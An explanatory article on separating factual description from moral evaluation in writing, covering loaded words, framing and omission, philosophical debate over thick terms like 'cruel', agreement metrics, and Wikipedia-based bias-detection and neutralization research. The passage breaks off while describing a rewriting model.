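# Separating Factual Description from Moral Evaluation in AI Writing

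## What is the difference between describing something and judging it?

Most writing about people and events both reports what happened and judges it, often in the same sentence. A descriptive claim is a statement of how things are that does not itself include a judgment of whether they are good or bad ("The company has 2,000 employees"). An evaluative claim is a judgment that something is good or bad, right or wrong, better or worse ("The company has a good canteen"). Moral evaluation is a narrower category, limited to judgments of right and wrong conduct or good and bad character ("The company treated its staff unjustly"). Newsrooms have rules for keeping description and evaluation apart, and philosophers have argued for centuries about how the two connect. The distinction now matters for AI too, because people ask AI systems to summarize the news, draft reference articles and set out the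 facts of disputes.

The AI systems discussed here are language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train a model on a very large body of existing writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The text a person gives the model is called the prompt, and it can be a single question or a whole article with an instruction attached. Human writing mixes description and judgment, so a model trained on it may mix them too, even when no one asks it to.

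*Evaluating Language*, a section of an open-access logic textbook on LibreTexts, illustrates the difference with three sentences. "Bob is tall" only describes, and "Bob is good" only evaluates. "Bob is nosy" does both, because it says that Bob is curious about other people's affairs and expresses disapproval of it. Philosophers call words that describe and evaluate together, such as "cruel" and "courageous", thick terms. A writer can drop the disapproval by writing that Bob is very curious about other people's affairs. The textbook's political example is "rebel" and "freedom fighter", which it says both describe someone in armed resistance to an existing government and differ only in the judgment they convey. A loaded word is one that conveys approval or disapproval along with its factual content.

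A descriptive claim can be false, as "The company dismissed 900 people" would be if the real number were 300. A report of someone else's judgment is also descriptive. English for Journalists' *Loaded words* (2020) recalls that a senior editor at *The New York Times* would object to the sentence "Though disappointing, these numbers are not worrying economists" by asking who was disappointed. As worded, the sentence expresses the newspaper's own disappointment. If the reporter writes instead that economists said they were disappointed, the sentence states a fact about economists rather than a judgment by the newspaper.

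The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the gap between description and judgment in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that moral writers begin with "is" and "is not", then switch to "ought" without notice, and never explain how the new relation can be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". Readers commonly conclude from this that no "ought" follows from "is" statements alone. For example, the fact that a company dismissed people in December does not entail that it acted wrongly, unless one adds a premise such as "Companies ought not to dismiss people in December". Hume also located vice in the disapproval that an observer feels, but one can accept his point about inference without that theory.

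*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models handle this distinction, using 697 scenarios in which two people have identical qualifications but differ in traits such as race or gender. The researchers asked six models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-32B) who was likely to do better and, separately, who should. A prediction can properly reflect known discrimination, but a decision that copied the prediction would discriminate. In one hiring case, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the employer would pick the candidate from the privileged group, but chose the other candidate when asked who should get the interview. GPT-5.5 treated the two as equal both times. The researchers also measured how much more often each model treated the pair equally when deciding than when predicting.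 Across all the scenarios, this gap was +0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and +0.52 for Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.5 it was −0.14, or about zero without an instruction to select one candidate. Unlike most ordinary prose, these prompts make explicit whether the answer should be a prediction or a judgment.

### One event, six versions

Suppose a company dismissed 300 of its 2,000 employees on 20 December, with six months' pay, after two years of losses. The table gives a plain report of those facts and five versions that judge the company, each changing one thing in the plain report.

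| How the judgment enters | Version |
|---|---|
| It does not | The company dismissed 300 of its 2,000 employees on 20 December, with six months' pay, after two years of losses. |
| Explicit verdict | The company was wrong to dismiss 300 of its 2,000 employees on 20 December, with six months' pay, after two years of losses. |
| Loaded verb | The company axed 300 of its 2,000 employees on 20 December, with six months' pay, after two years of losses. |
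| Doubting verb of report | The company dismissed 300 of its 2,000 employees on 20 December, with six months' pay. It claimed that it had made losses for two years. |
| Pointed detail | Days before Christmas, the company dismissed 300 of its 2,000 employees, with six months' pay, after two years of losses. |
| Omission | The company dismissed 300 of its 2,000 employees on 20 December, after two years of losses. |

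An explicit verdict is the easiest kind of judgment to handle, because readers can see it and disagree. The judgment in "axed" is less obvious. The word reports the same event as "dismissed" but also suggests brutality, which *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of research on slanted news, classes as connotation bias. The softer "let go" is also slanted, because it favours the company. News agencies tend to use a more specific word instead. According to News Literacy Matters' *What exactly is loaded language and how should journalists handle it* (2020), Reuters advises its reporters to replace "terrorist" with "bomber", "hijacker" or "gunman" and let readers draw their own conclusions.

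The verb "claimed" affects how much readers trust the statement it introduces. Oxford University Press' *Verbs to avoid for attribution*, a page for journalism students, warns that it makes a source's remarks look controversial and possibly wrong, and recommends "said" instead. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) lists "claim" as a doubting device, along with "pretend" and "so-called", and contrasts these with affirming verbs such as "point out" and "confirm". In AI-written text about the war in Ukraine, *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026), which compares four models, counts 224 instances of Russia "claims" and 20 of Ukraine "denies". These counts are weaker evidence of slant than they seem, because Russia may have made more assertions, and the same text also used "confirmed" for Russia about twice as often as for Ukraine.

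Grammar can carry a judgment without any loaded words. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) treats grammatical bias as a separate category from word choice and stigmatizing labels, because active and passive constructions highlight or hide who acted. "Three hundred employees lost their jobs" leaves out the company. The order of clauses matters too. "Although it paid them for six months, the company dismissed 300 people" and "Although it dismissed 300 people, the company paid them for six months" contain the same facts, but the first makes the company look worse. In the Ukraine texts, "Despite Ukrainian resistance, Russia continues to advance" appeared 30 times, while the reverse pattern, with Ukraine holding despite Russian challenges, appeared six times. Such choices are part of framing, which in communication scholar Robert Entman's standard sense means selecting and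 arranging information so that one interpretation stands out.

The last two versions in the table slant by selective emphasis, the choice of which true facts to include, leave out or put first. "Days before Christmas" is accurate but less exact than "20 December", and it makes readers think of families at the holiday. The version that omits the severance pay contains no slanted phrase, yet readers will picture people leaving with nothing. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train a program on marked-up examples. *Predicting Sentence-Level Factuality of News and Bias of Media Outlets* (2023) had annotators label 300 articles sentence by sentence, and excluded slant and bias by omission because neither fitted that format. A program trained on such labels therefore gets no examples of omissions marked as bias.

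### Deleting the loaded words

Several of these devices usually appear together:

"Days before Christmas, the company callously axed 300 employees, claiming that it had lost money for two years."

An editor who strikes out "callously" and replaces the two slanted verbs gets this:

"Days before Christmas, the company dismissed 300 employees, saying that it had lost money for two years."

Every word is now neutral and every statement true, but most readers would still conclude that the company behaved heartlessly. This is an implied verdict, a judgment the text leads readers to make without stating it. To weaken it, the editor has to change the facts presented, by giving the calendar date and restoring the mention of six months' pay. Facts can also be selected to favour the company. "After two years of losses, the company gave 300 departing employees six months' pay" makes the company look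 generous without a word of praise.

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White et al., 2019) examines how common each sort of slant is. For each of 100 news events, annotators read coverage from Fox News, *The New York Times* and the Huffington Post and marked every passage that tended to sway readers' feelings towards one of the main people or groups. Of the 1,727 marked passages, 28% slanted by wording and 72% by the choice of information. The researchers suggest that journalists consciously avoid biased wording but let biased selection through. These proportions come from three American outlets between 2010 and 2019 and may not hold for text that a model writes.

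"In Plain Sight" notes that slanted wording can usually be fixed within the sentence without changing its meaning, whereas whether a choice of facts is slanted depends on context. Fox News reported that Democratic candidates who called for the release of a government report were also collecting supporters' email addresses, a detail that would be harmless in an article about campaigning. When annotators could not agree whether a detail was background or slant, they checked whether another outlet had also printed it. This test is sensible, but it fails when all three outlets in the study omit the same fact. Nearly half of the slant by information (48.7%) was in quotations. A reporter who quotes only a furious ex-employee attributes the judgment correctly but still chooses which judgment readers see.

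### Four abilities

Researchers test four abilities, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Recognizing evaluation means deciding whether an existing text contains a judgment of its subject; the model should answer yes for the "axed" version. Avoiding evaluation means writing a report from the bare facts of the dismissals without adding "callous" or "days before Christmas". Removing evaluation, or neutralization, means rewriting a slanted text to remove the judgment while keeping the facts. Labelling means marking the evaluative passages without changing the text.

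The severance pay example shows how much these tasks differ. A researcher testing whether a model avoids slant has supplied the facts, and so can check whether the model left out the six months' pay. A model asked to recognize or remove slant may see only a report that omits the pay, and it needs a second source to detect the omission. *NeuS* (2022) accordingly treats neutral writing as summarizing several reports of the same event. Removal can also go too far, since a model that deletes "axed 300 employees" altogether also deletes the fact that 300 people lost their jobs.

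Labelling requires more detail than a yes or no. *MABPD* (2026) divides the work among several cooperating programs. The main detector returns a bias score between 0 and 1, a confidence measure, and a list of the biased passages with the position and type of each. Another component names the dominant framing from a set of twelve. Readers can check labels like these against the text, which they can't do with a score alone.

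Some researchers ask a model to add framing rather than remove it. The prompt in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tells a model that it is "a careful text editor" and has it rephrase a claim in a given style, for instance with emotional or sensationalist language, under the rule "Do not add or remove factual content." That rule is hard to follow when the style presents the claim as widely accepted, because "Most people agree that the company was losing money" adds a claim about what most people believe.

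### Scoring a program against a human

Researchers usually measure recognition by having people label a set of sentences and then comparing a program's labels with theirs. In a hypothetical example, a human annotator and a program each sort the same 100 sentences.

| | Human: evaluative | Human: not evaluative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: evaluative | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Program: not evaluative | 5 | 70 | 75 |
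| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all sentences that the program labels as the human did, which here is (15 + 70) / 100 = 0.85. It makes programs look better than they are when one label is rare. A program that never flagged anything would score 0.80 here despite missing every sentence the human flagged.

Precision is the share of the program's flags that are right, 15 / 25 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the evaluative sentences that the program finds, 15 / 20 = 0.75. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. It is low whenever either one is low. In an extreme case, Fan and colleagues used a ready-made list of opinion words to find slanted wording, and it had a precision of 28% and a recall of 0.65%, for an F1 of 1.28%.

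Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. In the table, the human labels 20% of sentences evaluative and the program labels 25%. If both had labelled at random at those rates, they would have agreed on "evaluative" for 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of sentences and on "not evaluative" for 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, or 65% in all. They actually agreed on 85%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The program that never flags anything also scores 0.

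Researchers use kappa to check human annotators against each other and to check a model judge, which is a language model that labels or scores texts in place of a human annotator. Bhargava and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the answers of their six models. A human labelled 720 of the same answers and agreed with the judge on 98.8%, with a kappa of 0.978. The judge only had to identify which candidate, if either, came out better.

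Finding slant in news is much harder, even for people. When two of Fan and colleagues' annotators worked separately, the overlap between the passages they marked (F1) was 0.34 for slant by information and 0.14 for slant by wording. Each annotator's marks overlapped much more with the final version the pair agreed on after discussion (0.70 and 0.56). The annotators disagreed mostly about whether a passage was slanted at all. When both had marked the same passage, they agreed well on whom it concerned (κ = 0.92) and whether it was favourable (κ = 0.84).

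## Can the description be separated from the evaluation at all?

A writer who replaces "nosy" with "very curious about other people's affairs" assumes that the word combines a description with disapproval, and that the two can be separated. Philosophers have debated since the mid-twentieth century whether this is true of thick terms in general, often using "cruel" as an example. If the two can't be separated, an editor who replaces "cruel" with neutral words changes the claim about what happened as well as removing the judgment.

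*Thick Ethical Concepts*, Pekka Väyrynen's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts thick terms with thin ones. Thin terms such as "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" evaluate but describe very little, while thick terms such as "selfish" do both. Calling an act selfish normally conveys that it is bad in some way, but a selfish act must also put the agent's interests ahead of other people's. Separabilists think the evaluation and the description are distinct components that could in principle be separated. Inseparabilists think a thick term expresses a single fused concept with no neutral part to extract. Väyrynen has his own position in this dispute.

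### A description plus an attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson offered an early version of the two-part picture in "Persuasive Definitions" (1938). Stevenson thought that a word can have an emotive meaning as well as a descriptive one, and that either can change without the other. A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning without changing its emotive meaning. Someone who says "true courage is admitting your mistakes" keeps the admiration that "courage" attracts but directs it at different conduct.

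R. M. Hare developed a related view in *The Language of Morals* (1952). Hare was a non-cognitivist, meaning he did not think moral words mainly serve to state beliefs that could be true or false. On his account, "cruel" both describes conduct and condemns it, but a speaker can use the word without condemning, for example by saying that an act's cruelty was "just what made it such fun".

Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that description and evaluation cannot be separated so easily. Suppose someone accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. Foot claimed that this person cannot consistently deny that the remark is rude. But calling a remark rude condemns it. So the meaning of "rude" alone leads from a purely descriptive statement to an evaluation, which closes Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

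Hare replied that arguments of this form prove too much. His own examples were slurs, but "lewd" makes the same point. If "rude" follows from its description, then "lewd" follows from "overt sexual display", and anyone who admits that a dance is an overt sexual display must condemn it. But they clearly don't have to condemn it. At most, they must accept that the dance is lewd in some neutral sense. Foot's answer to people who refuse the word was that a dried plum is still a prune even if someone won't call it one. That may justify the step from the description to the word "lewd", but it doesn't show that anyone who accepts the word must also condemn the dance.

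### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell's argument, published in 1981, is the main case against separating the two. Applied to "cruel", Väyrynen's reconstruction of it runs as follows:

1. If "cruel" were a neutral description that fits all and only cruel acts, plus an attitude, then a person could learn which acts are cruel from the description alone, without understanding why people condemn them.
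2. Nobody could learn the word that way. Mastering it means applying it correctly to new cases and noticing one's own mistakes, and this takes a grasp of its evaluative point.
3. So "cruel" is not a neutral description of that kind plus an attitude.

To support the claim about learning, McDowell imagines an outsider to a close-knit moral community. The outsider can list everything that members have called by the name of some virtue, but must share, or at least imagine, their outlook to predict what they will apply the name to next. Hilary Putnam made the point with "cruel" in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). The word's descriptive part cannot be "causing deep suffering", because surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain without being cruel, and a person who sets out to ruin a young artist's talent may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. Adding "unjustified"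 would exclude the surgeons, but "unjustified" is an evaluation.

Bernard Williams, who coined the term "thick concept" in 1985, called such concepts both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether an act is cruel depends on what happened, and if it is cruel, that is often a reason not to do it. Williams also thought that many thick concepts make sense only within a particular way of life. "Lewd" has little use outside a certain kind of sexual morality, which helps explain why an outsider would struggle with it.

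The outsider might still succeed. People could recognize water before anyone knew that it was H2O, and an outsider might likewise recognize a neutral pattern in cruel acts that nobody has yet described. To rule this out, McDowell needs the stronger claim that no neutral similarity, known or unknown, unites cruel acts. Philosophers call this claim shapelessness. A language model that applied "cruel" correctly to new cases would not settle the matter, because it would have learned the word from people who grasp its evaluative point.

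Separabilists have a better reply: they can accept what McDowell says about learning and reject his opening premise. Stephan Burton proposed in 1992 that "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". Not every instance qualifies, and the details that decide which ones do are not part of the word's meaning. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) similarly suggested that to call an act "courageous" is to say that it is good because it involves accepting harm or risk for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. An outsider would have to know which goals are good to apply this analysis, but it uses only ordinary description and the thin words "good" and "evil". Both proposals separate description from evaluation without supplying a neutral phrase that covers exactly the same acts. McDowell's argument therefore counts against exact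 neutral equivalents, but it does not show that description and evaluation are fused.

Simon Blackburn raises another objection to inseparabilism. Some men call women "cute" because they admire an infantile, unthreatening appearance. A critic wants to agree that the appearance is there but deny that it deserves admiration, which seems impossible if the word fuses description and evaluation. Inseparabilists can answer that a fused concept may still imply a general description, such as "has to do with an unthreatening appearance", and that the critic can attack the admiration on that basis. This gives them a rough neutral description of what "cute" is about, though not a synonym for it.

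### Judgment as background

Inseparabilists and many separabilists assume that the evaluation is part of what a thick term means. Väyrynen denies this. He thinks a speaker who calls Isolde chaste asserts something about her sexual restraint, and that listeners take the speaker's approval for granted because they know that most people who use the word approve of such restraint.

His argument starts from people who reject the ideal of chastity. They avoid saying not only "Isolde is chaste" but also "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?" If approval were part of what speakers assert with the word, the negative sentence and the question should not convey it. Both do, much as "Have you stopped smoking?" implies that the person used to smoke, whatever the answer. Speakers can also set the approval aside. Someone with no view on chastity can say that Isolde "can be truthfully and neutrally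 described as being chaste", whether or not that is a good thing. A visitor who complains that a carnival "just wasn't lewd" and hopes for better next year is clearly not condemning lewdness.

Flat denials sound much worse. "Mocking him was cruel, and not bad in any way" is close to a contradiction. Väyrynen concludes that the evaluation is normally "not at issue", meaning it belongs to the word's standard interpretation and stays in the background unless someone challenges it. Speakers can suspend it indirectly but can't cancel it outright.

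The rival view, that the evaluation is part of the meaning, explains the flat denial more simply, as a real contradiction. It can also explain why people avoid the negative sentences. Felka and Franzén, in *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents*, argue that a speaker who thought nobody was bad for being sexually overt could say something more informative than "Mick is not lewd", such as "There are no lewd people". Singling out Mick suggests that other people are lewd, which is enough to put an objector off. So the way "lewd" and "chaste" behave in negative sentences fits both theories. The carnival example is harder for the rival view to explain, although not everyone hears such sentences as acceptable, literal uses of the word.

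Felka and Franzén also point out that slurs have obvious neutral counterparts ("Germans" for "Krauts"), whereas "rude", "noble" and "heroic" often lack even a rough one. Väyrynen agrees that neutral paraphrases are rarely available but attributes this to context. A remark must be more offensive to count as rude on some occasions than on others, and generosity with money differs from generosity with time, so no fixed phrase will match either word in all cases.

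### Taking the judgment back

Much of this debate relies on philosophers' own sense of which sentences sound contradictory. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, showed 868 ordinary English speakers sentences such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy". Participants rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). After excluding people who failed a training round, the researchers analysed 779 responses. Six of the thick terms were negative (cowardly, cruel, manipulative, rude, selfish, vicious) and six were positive (compassionate, courageous, friendly, generous, honest, virtuous). Each participant saw only one kind of sentence.

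For comparison, other participants rated sentences in which the speaker took back either an entailment or a conversational implicature. An entailment follows from the meaning of the words, so calling something a couch entails that it is furniture. A conversational implicature is something listeners infer although the speaker has not said it. "Zoe ate some of the cookies" suggests that she left a few, but the speaker can add that she may have eaten them all.

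| What the speaker takes back | Mean contradiction rating |
|---|---|
| Entailment (a couch is furniture) | 7.33 |
| Judgment in a negative thick term, about behaviour | 7.29 |
| Judgment in a negative thick term, about character | 7.21 |
| Judgment in a positive thick term, about character | 6.22 |
| Judgment in a positive thick term, about behaviour | 5.98 |
| General implicature ("some" suggests "not all") | 3.04 |
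| Implicature that depends on the situation (good value suggests "buy it") | 2.70 |

Thick terms were rated much closer to entailments than to implicatures, and the negative terms alone did not differ significantly from entailments. "Cruel" had the highest ratings of the twelve terms (8.05 for behaviour and 7.88 for character), and "honest" had the lowest (5.12 and 5.57). Willemsen and Reuter conclude that the data favour the view that the evaluation is part of the terms' meaning.

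Väyrynen rightly objects that this does not follow, because the experiment tested only flat denials, which his theory also predicts will sound wrong. The results do count against the idea that the evaluation is an ordinary conversational implicature, which Willemsen and Reuter attribute to Väyrynen but which he rejects in his entry. A better test of his theory would use indirect sentences like the one about the carnival. The comparison sentences were also few and uneven. One of the four entailments, about a lake, scored only 6.10, well below "cruel".

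No theory of thick terms had predicted the gap between positive and negative words. Willemsen and Reuter considered two explanations. The first is that people can easily imagine someone being too honest, but not someone being cruel to just the right degree, so a speaker who withdraws praise makes sense to them. This explains the gap better for behaviour than for character, since honesty is rarely a bad trait, yet the gap appeared for both. The second is that negative words damage reputations, so people may be unwilling to let a speaker use one and then withdraw the criticism. If so, the high rating for "cruel" partly reflects disapproval of the speaker and is weaker evidence about what the word means. *The polarity effect of evaluative language* (Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter, 2022) found the same gap for thin terms such as "good" and "bad", so its cause is unlikely to be the way thick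 terms combine description with judgment.

A more explicit disclaimer helped only with positive thick terms. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, had the speaker deny saying anything positive or negative and then add "I mean this in a fully neutral way." Among 700 participants, positive terms averaged 4.90, just under the midpoint of the same scale, and negative ones about 6.3. Answers for positive terms were split, with 1 and 9 the most common. The researchers explain the difference between positive and negative terms by suggesting that people expect ordinary decency of one another. "Honest" can therefore report that someone met that standard without praising them, but there is no comparable standard for cruelty.

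Condemning an act is also different from telling someone what to do. *Does Evaluative Language Provide Reasons to Act?*, by Willemsen and Martens, describes an experiment with 601 people in which a speaker called an action cruel, for instance, and then denied saying that the person should have acted differently. The average contradiction rating for negative thick terms such as "cruel" was 3.63, about the same as for general implicatures (3.66) and far below entailments (8.01). So people readily accept that a speaker can call an act cruel without recommending a different one, though they resist the idea that the speaker can do so without judging the act negatively.

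### "Truly cruel" and "truly narrow"

Researchers can study thick terms by asking people about odd sentences or by counting how writers use the terms. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023) looked for a pattern that separates evaluative adjectives from words that merely have pleasant or unpleasant associations. The dictionaries that programs use to score words as positive or negative can't make this distinction. One gives "sunny" and "honest" the same score, although calling a day sunny does not express approval of anyone.

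The researchers reasoned that "truly" and "really" often stress an evaluation, so writers should use "truly courageous" more readily than "truly narrow". They took 45 adjectives and counted how often each followed "truly" or "really" in a large collection of American English. They divided each rate by its average across all 45 adjectives and took the mean of the two results. For example, "cruel" followed "truly" 0.40 times per thousand uses (the average was 0.84) and "really" 3.57 times (the average was 5.60), so its score is (0.40/0.84 + 3.57/5.60) / 2, or 0.56.

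Thin terms averaged 2.31, non-moral thick terms such as "boring" and "delicious" 1.75, and moral thick terms 0.99. Words with merely pleasant or unpleasant associations averaged 0.25, and plain descriptive words 0.22. The modifier "very" showed no such pattern, so people's preference for intensifying certain words doesn't fully explain the result. A statistical model using only the score sorted evaluative from non-evaluative words with 90.7% accuracy. This figure measures agreement with the researchers' own sorting, which they based mostly on their intuitions and the philosophical literature.

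The model got four words wrong, including "cruel", which it classed as non-evaluative with almost the same score as "rich" (0.57). Yet Willemsen and Reuter's participants were least willing to let a speaker withdraw the judgment in "cruel". How often writers emphasize a word is evidently a poor guide to how hard its judgment is to withdraw, and a program that used this score to find loaded words would miss "cruel", one of the clearest cases.

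Colombo and Cassani (2022), in *An experimental and computational study of thick terms*, combined the two methods. They ran a cancellation task and a Cloze task, in which people fill in a missing word, and compared the results with each word's affective valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it feels) and with the words it tends to appear with in large bodies of text. Both properties predicted how easily speakers could cancel the evaluation. Colombo and Cassani suggest that people link description to judgment through automatic associations, which they probably acquire by repeatedly meeting the same words together. This is compatible with Väyrynen's theory but does not establish it, since people could learn part of a word's meaning in the same way. Language models also learn from which words occur together, so text alone may give them much of the judgment in "cruel".

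In a later talk, *In the Thick of It* (2024), the same two researchers reported that valence, or how pleasant a word is, does not fully explain how thick terms behave in English, Dutch and Italian. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) compared thick terms with descriptive words of similar valence in the same three languages and still found differences. Unlike the earlier experiments, it found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick terms. The earlier experiments used only native English speakers and a short list of words, so their high ratings for "cruel" itself are safer to rely on than a general rule about negative words.

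### Rewriting "cruel"

Suppose an article states that "the company's handling of the dismissals was cruel", and an editor wants to keep the facts but remove the moral judgment. On Hare's view, the editor should be able to substitute a neutral phrase that describes the same conduct without condemning it. Such a phrase is hard to find. "Caused the employees distress" is true of almost any dismissal. "Caused the employees needless distress" is closer, but "needless" is itself a judgment.

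Elstein and Hurka's kind of analysis explains this difficulty. They find two evaluations in "courageous", one of the whole act and one within the description, which requires the agent's goals to be good. If "cruel" has a similar structure, an editor who removes the overall condemnation still leaves a judgment about whether the company's reasons justified the distress. Removing that judgment too leaves a sentence that is true but says less than the original.

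McDowell, Williams and Putnam hold that any neutral substitute for "cruel" changes what the article says. Suppose the company told people by text message, five days before Christmas. The editor could report exactly that, and many readers would prefer it, but it is a different claim, because it could be true even if the handling was not cruel. The loss can matter when a writer is explaining events. Putnam observed that historians use "cruel" this way, as when they write that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions. A list of punishments might not explain the rebellions as well, because it leaves out what the punishments had in common.

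Väyrynen's theory is more encouraging. If the condemnation is not part of what the sentence asserts, a neutral version can in principle preserve the assertion. But what "cruel" describes varies from case to case, so a fixed list of replacements won't work, and the editor has to know what this company did. A language model given only the sentence lacks that knowledge.

If someone used the word, the editor can avoid the problem by attributing it: "Former employees called the company's handling of the dismissals cruel." That sentence is descriptive on any of these theories. Keeping "cruel" in the article's own voice and adding that no criticism is intended would be worse, because most readers would probably see a contradiction.

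## How do programs detect loaded words and opinion stated as fact?

Much of the work on detecting loaded words began with Wikipedia's public edit history. The site's volunteer editors constantly have to rewrite words like "cruel", and old versions of its articles remain available, often with a short comment explaining the change. Researchers could therefore collect thousands of slanted sentences, each paired with the version an editor thought neutral, without paying anyone to write them.

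### Wikipedia's rules

Editors work under the neutral point of view policy, or NPOV. It requires them to represent the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion and without editorial bias. Five rules make this more concrete:

- Do not state opinions as facts. An article should not call genocide evil in its own voice, but it may report that a named person did.
- Do not state seriously contested assertions as facts.
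- Do not state facts as opinions. An article should have "the sky is blue", not "Smith believes the sky is blue".
- Prefer nonjudgmental language.
- Give opposing views prominence in proportion to their support in reliable sources.

Besides attributing a judgment, an editor can replace it with the facts behind it. For example, "John Doe is the best baseball player" might become a sentence about Doe's batting average. Wikipedia doesn't forbid any words, but it keeps a list of words to use with care.

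Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, divide Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy into tone and due weight, or the share of an article each viewpoint gets. Most quantitative research measures only tone, which a program can assess from the article alone. Assessing due weight or omission requires comparing the article with the sources. Even tone depends on context, since "dictator" may be slanted in one article and a fair reflection of the sources in another.

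### Which word did the editor change?

Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky built a dataset from these edits for their 2013 paper, *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*. They took 7,464 articles whose neutrality editors had disputed and looked for changes with a comment mentioning NPOV. They kept changes of up to five words and discarded those that only added a link or altered fewer than four characters, leaving 16,819 edits.

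A sample of 100 edits contained two broad kinds of bias. Framing bias, in this sense, comes from words that praise, disparage or take one side of a dispute. Epistemological bias makes a statement seem more or less believable than it should.

| Kind of bias | Word class | Share of edits | How it slants | An editor's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | One-sided terms | 38% | Adopt one side's vocabulary | "liberated" to "captured" (eastern Jerusalem) |
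| Framing | Intensifiers | 19% | Add subjective force | "fantastic" to "accurate" (reproductions of paintings) |
| Epistemological | Entailments | 25% | Imply a further claim | "murdered" to "killed" (three policemen) |
| Epistemological | Assertive verbs | 11% | Raise or lower the certainty of what someone said | "claimed" to "stated" |
| Epistemological | Hedges | 4% | Weaken a statement | "possibly higher" to "higher" (standard of living) |
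| Epistemological | Factive verbs | 3% | Take for granted that what follows is true | "revealed" to "indicated" (a research result) |

The neutral versions can still contain evaluation. "Accurate" is still praise for the reproductions, although readers can check it more easily than "fantastic". Epistemological bias depends on whether people accept the claim, which the sentence alone doesn't show. "The research revealed" is fine if everyone accepts the result but slanted if only one side does.

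Recasens and colleagues then built a program to find the word that an editor had changed. It used logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted clues about each word and converts the total into a probability. The clues included the word itself, its grammatical role and whether it appeared on published lists of hedges, factive verbs or opinion words. Other clues were the two words on each side and how often editors had already changed the same word in that article for neutrality.

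The test used 230 sentences in which an editor had changed exactly one word, and the program had to identify that word. Its first choice was right 34% of the time, and the right word was among its top three 59% of the time. A version that used only lists of positive and negative words scored 15%, and Wikipedia's own list of words to avoid scored 10%. Ten online workers also read each sentence. Their most popular choice was right 37% of the time, but individual workers were right only 30% of the time.

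These scores are low partly because only the editor's choice counted as correct. In "Some Christians eschew orthodox theology", the editor had replaced "orthodox" with "mainstream", while the program and the workers both picked "eschew", a reasonable answer because that word can also slant a sentence. But the test was easier than ordinary editing in one way. Every sentence contained a word that someone had already found objectionable, so neither the program nor the workers had to decide whether a sentence was slanted.

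In *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language*, Hube and Fetahu (2018) used a neural network that learns its own cues from examples instead of relying on word lists. It identified biased statements with a precision of 0.917, but precision doesn't measure recall, the share of all biased statements that it caught.

### From detection to rewriting

Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, built a much larger collection, the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, and used it to train programs that rewrite sentences as well as flag words. They started from 423,823 Wikipedia revisions, made between 2004 and 2019, that editors had justified by reference to NPOV. To isolate changes of wording, they ignored revisions that

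- changed more than one sentence;
- altered fewer than four characters, or more than half of the words;
- consisted mostly of proper nouns;
- corrected spelling or grammar;
- added references or links;
- changed only punctuation, tables or similar elements.

A program then matched each old sentence with its replacement by measuring how many word sequences they shared, and the researchers dropped pairs of very unequal length. The corpus has 181,496 sentence pairs, and in 55,503 of them the editor changed only one word of the original. It also has 385,639 sentences that editors left unchanged next to one they edited. The researchers treat these as neutral, although an editor may have overlooked a problem.

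They sorted 500 pairs by hand. Framing bias accounted for 57.7%, as when an editor changed "pilfered from" to "based on" in a sentence about a video game. Epistemological bias made up 25.0%, as when "revealing" is used in place of "alleging". Demographic bias, a new category for assumptions about groups, such as "his" in a sentence about programmers in general, made up 11.7%. The other 5.6% were noise, or edits that did not neutralize anything.

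The first of their two systems works in two stages. A tagger estimates the probability *p* that each word is biased:

*p* = σ(*b*·*W*₁ + *e*·*W*₂ + *c*)

Here *b* is a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. It comes from BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 that processes a whole sentence at once. The term *e* encodes the clues that Recasens and colleagues used, such as whether the word is a hedge. The program learns the weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the constant *c* during training, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. In training, the correct answer is 1 for a word the editor changed or deleted and 0 for every other word. The tagger also receives the article's topic, because neutrality edits are more common in some subjects, such as politics and history.

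An editing program then writes a new sentence. It first learns what neutral prose looks like by restoring neutral sentences from which the researchers have dropped a quarter of the words, on average, and slightly shuffled the rest. To tell it where to make changes, the system adjusts the numbers *h* that represent each word of the original:

*h*′ = *h* + *p*·*v*

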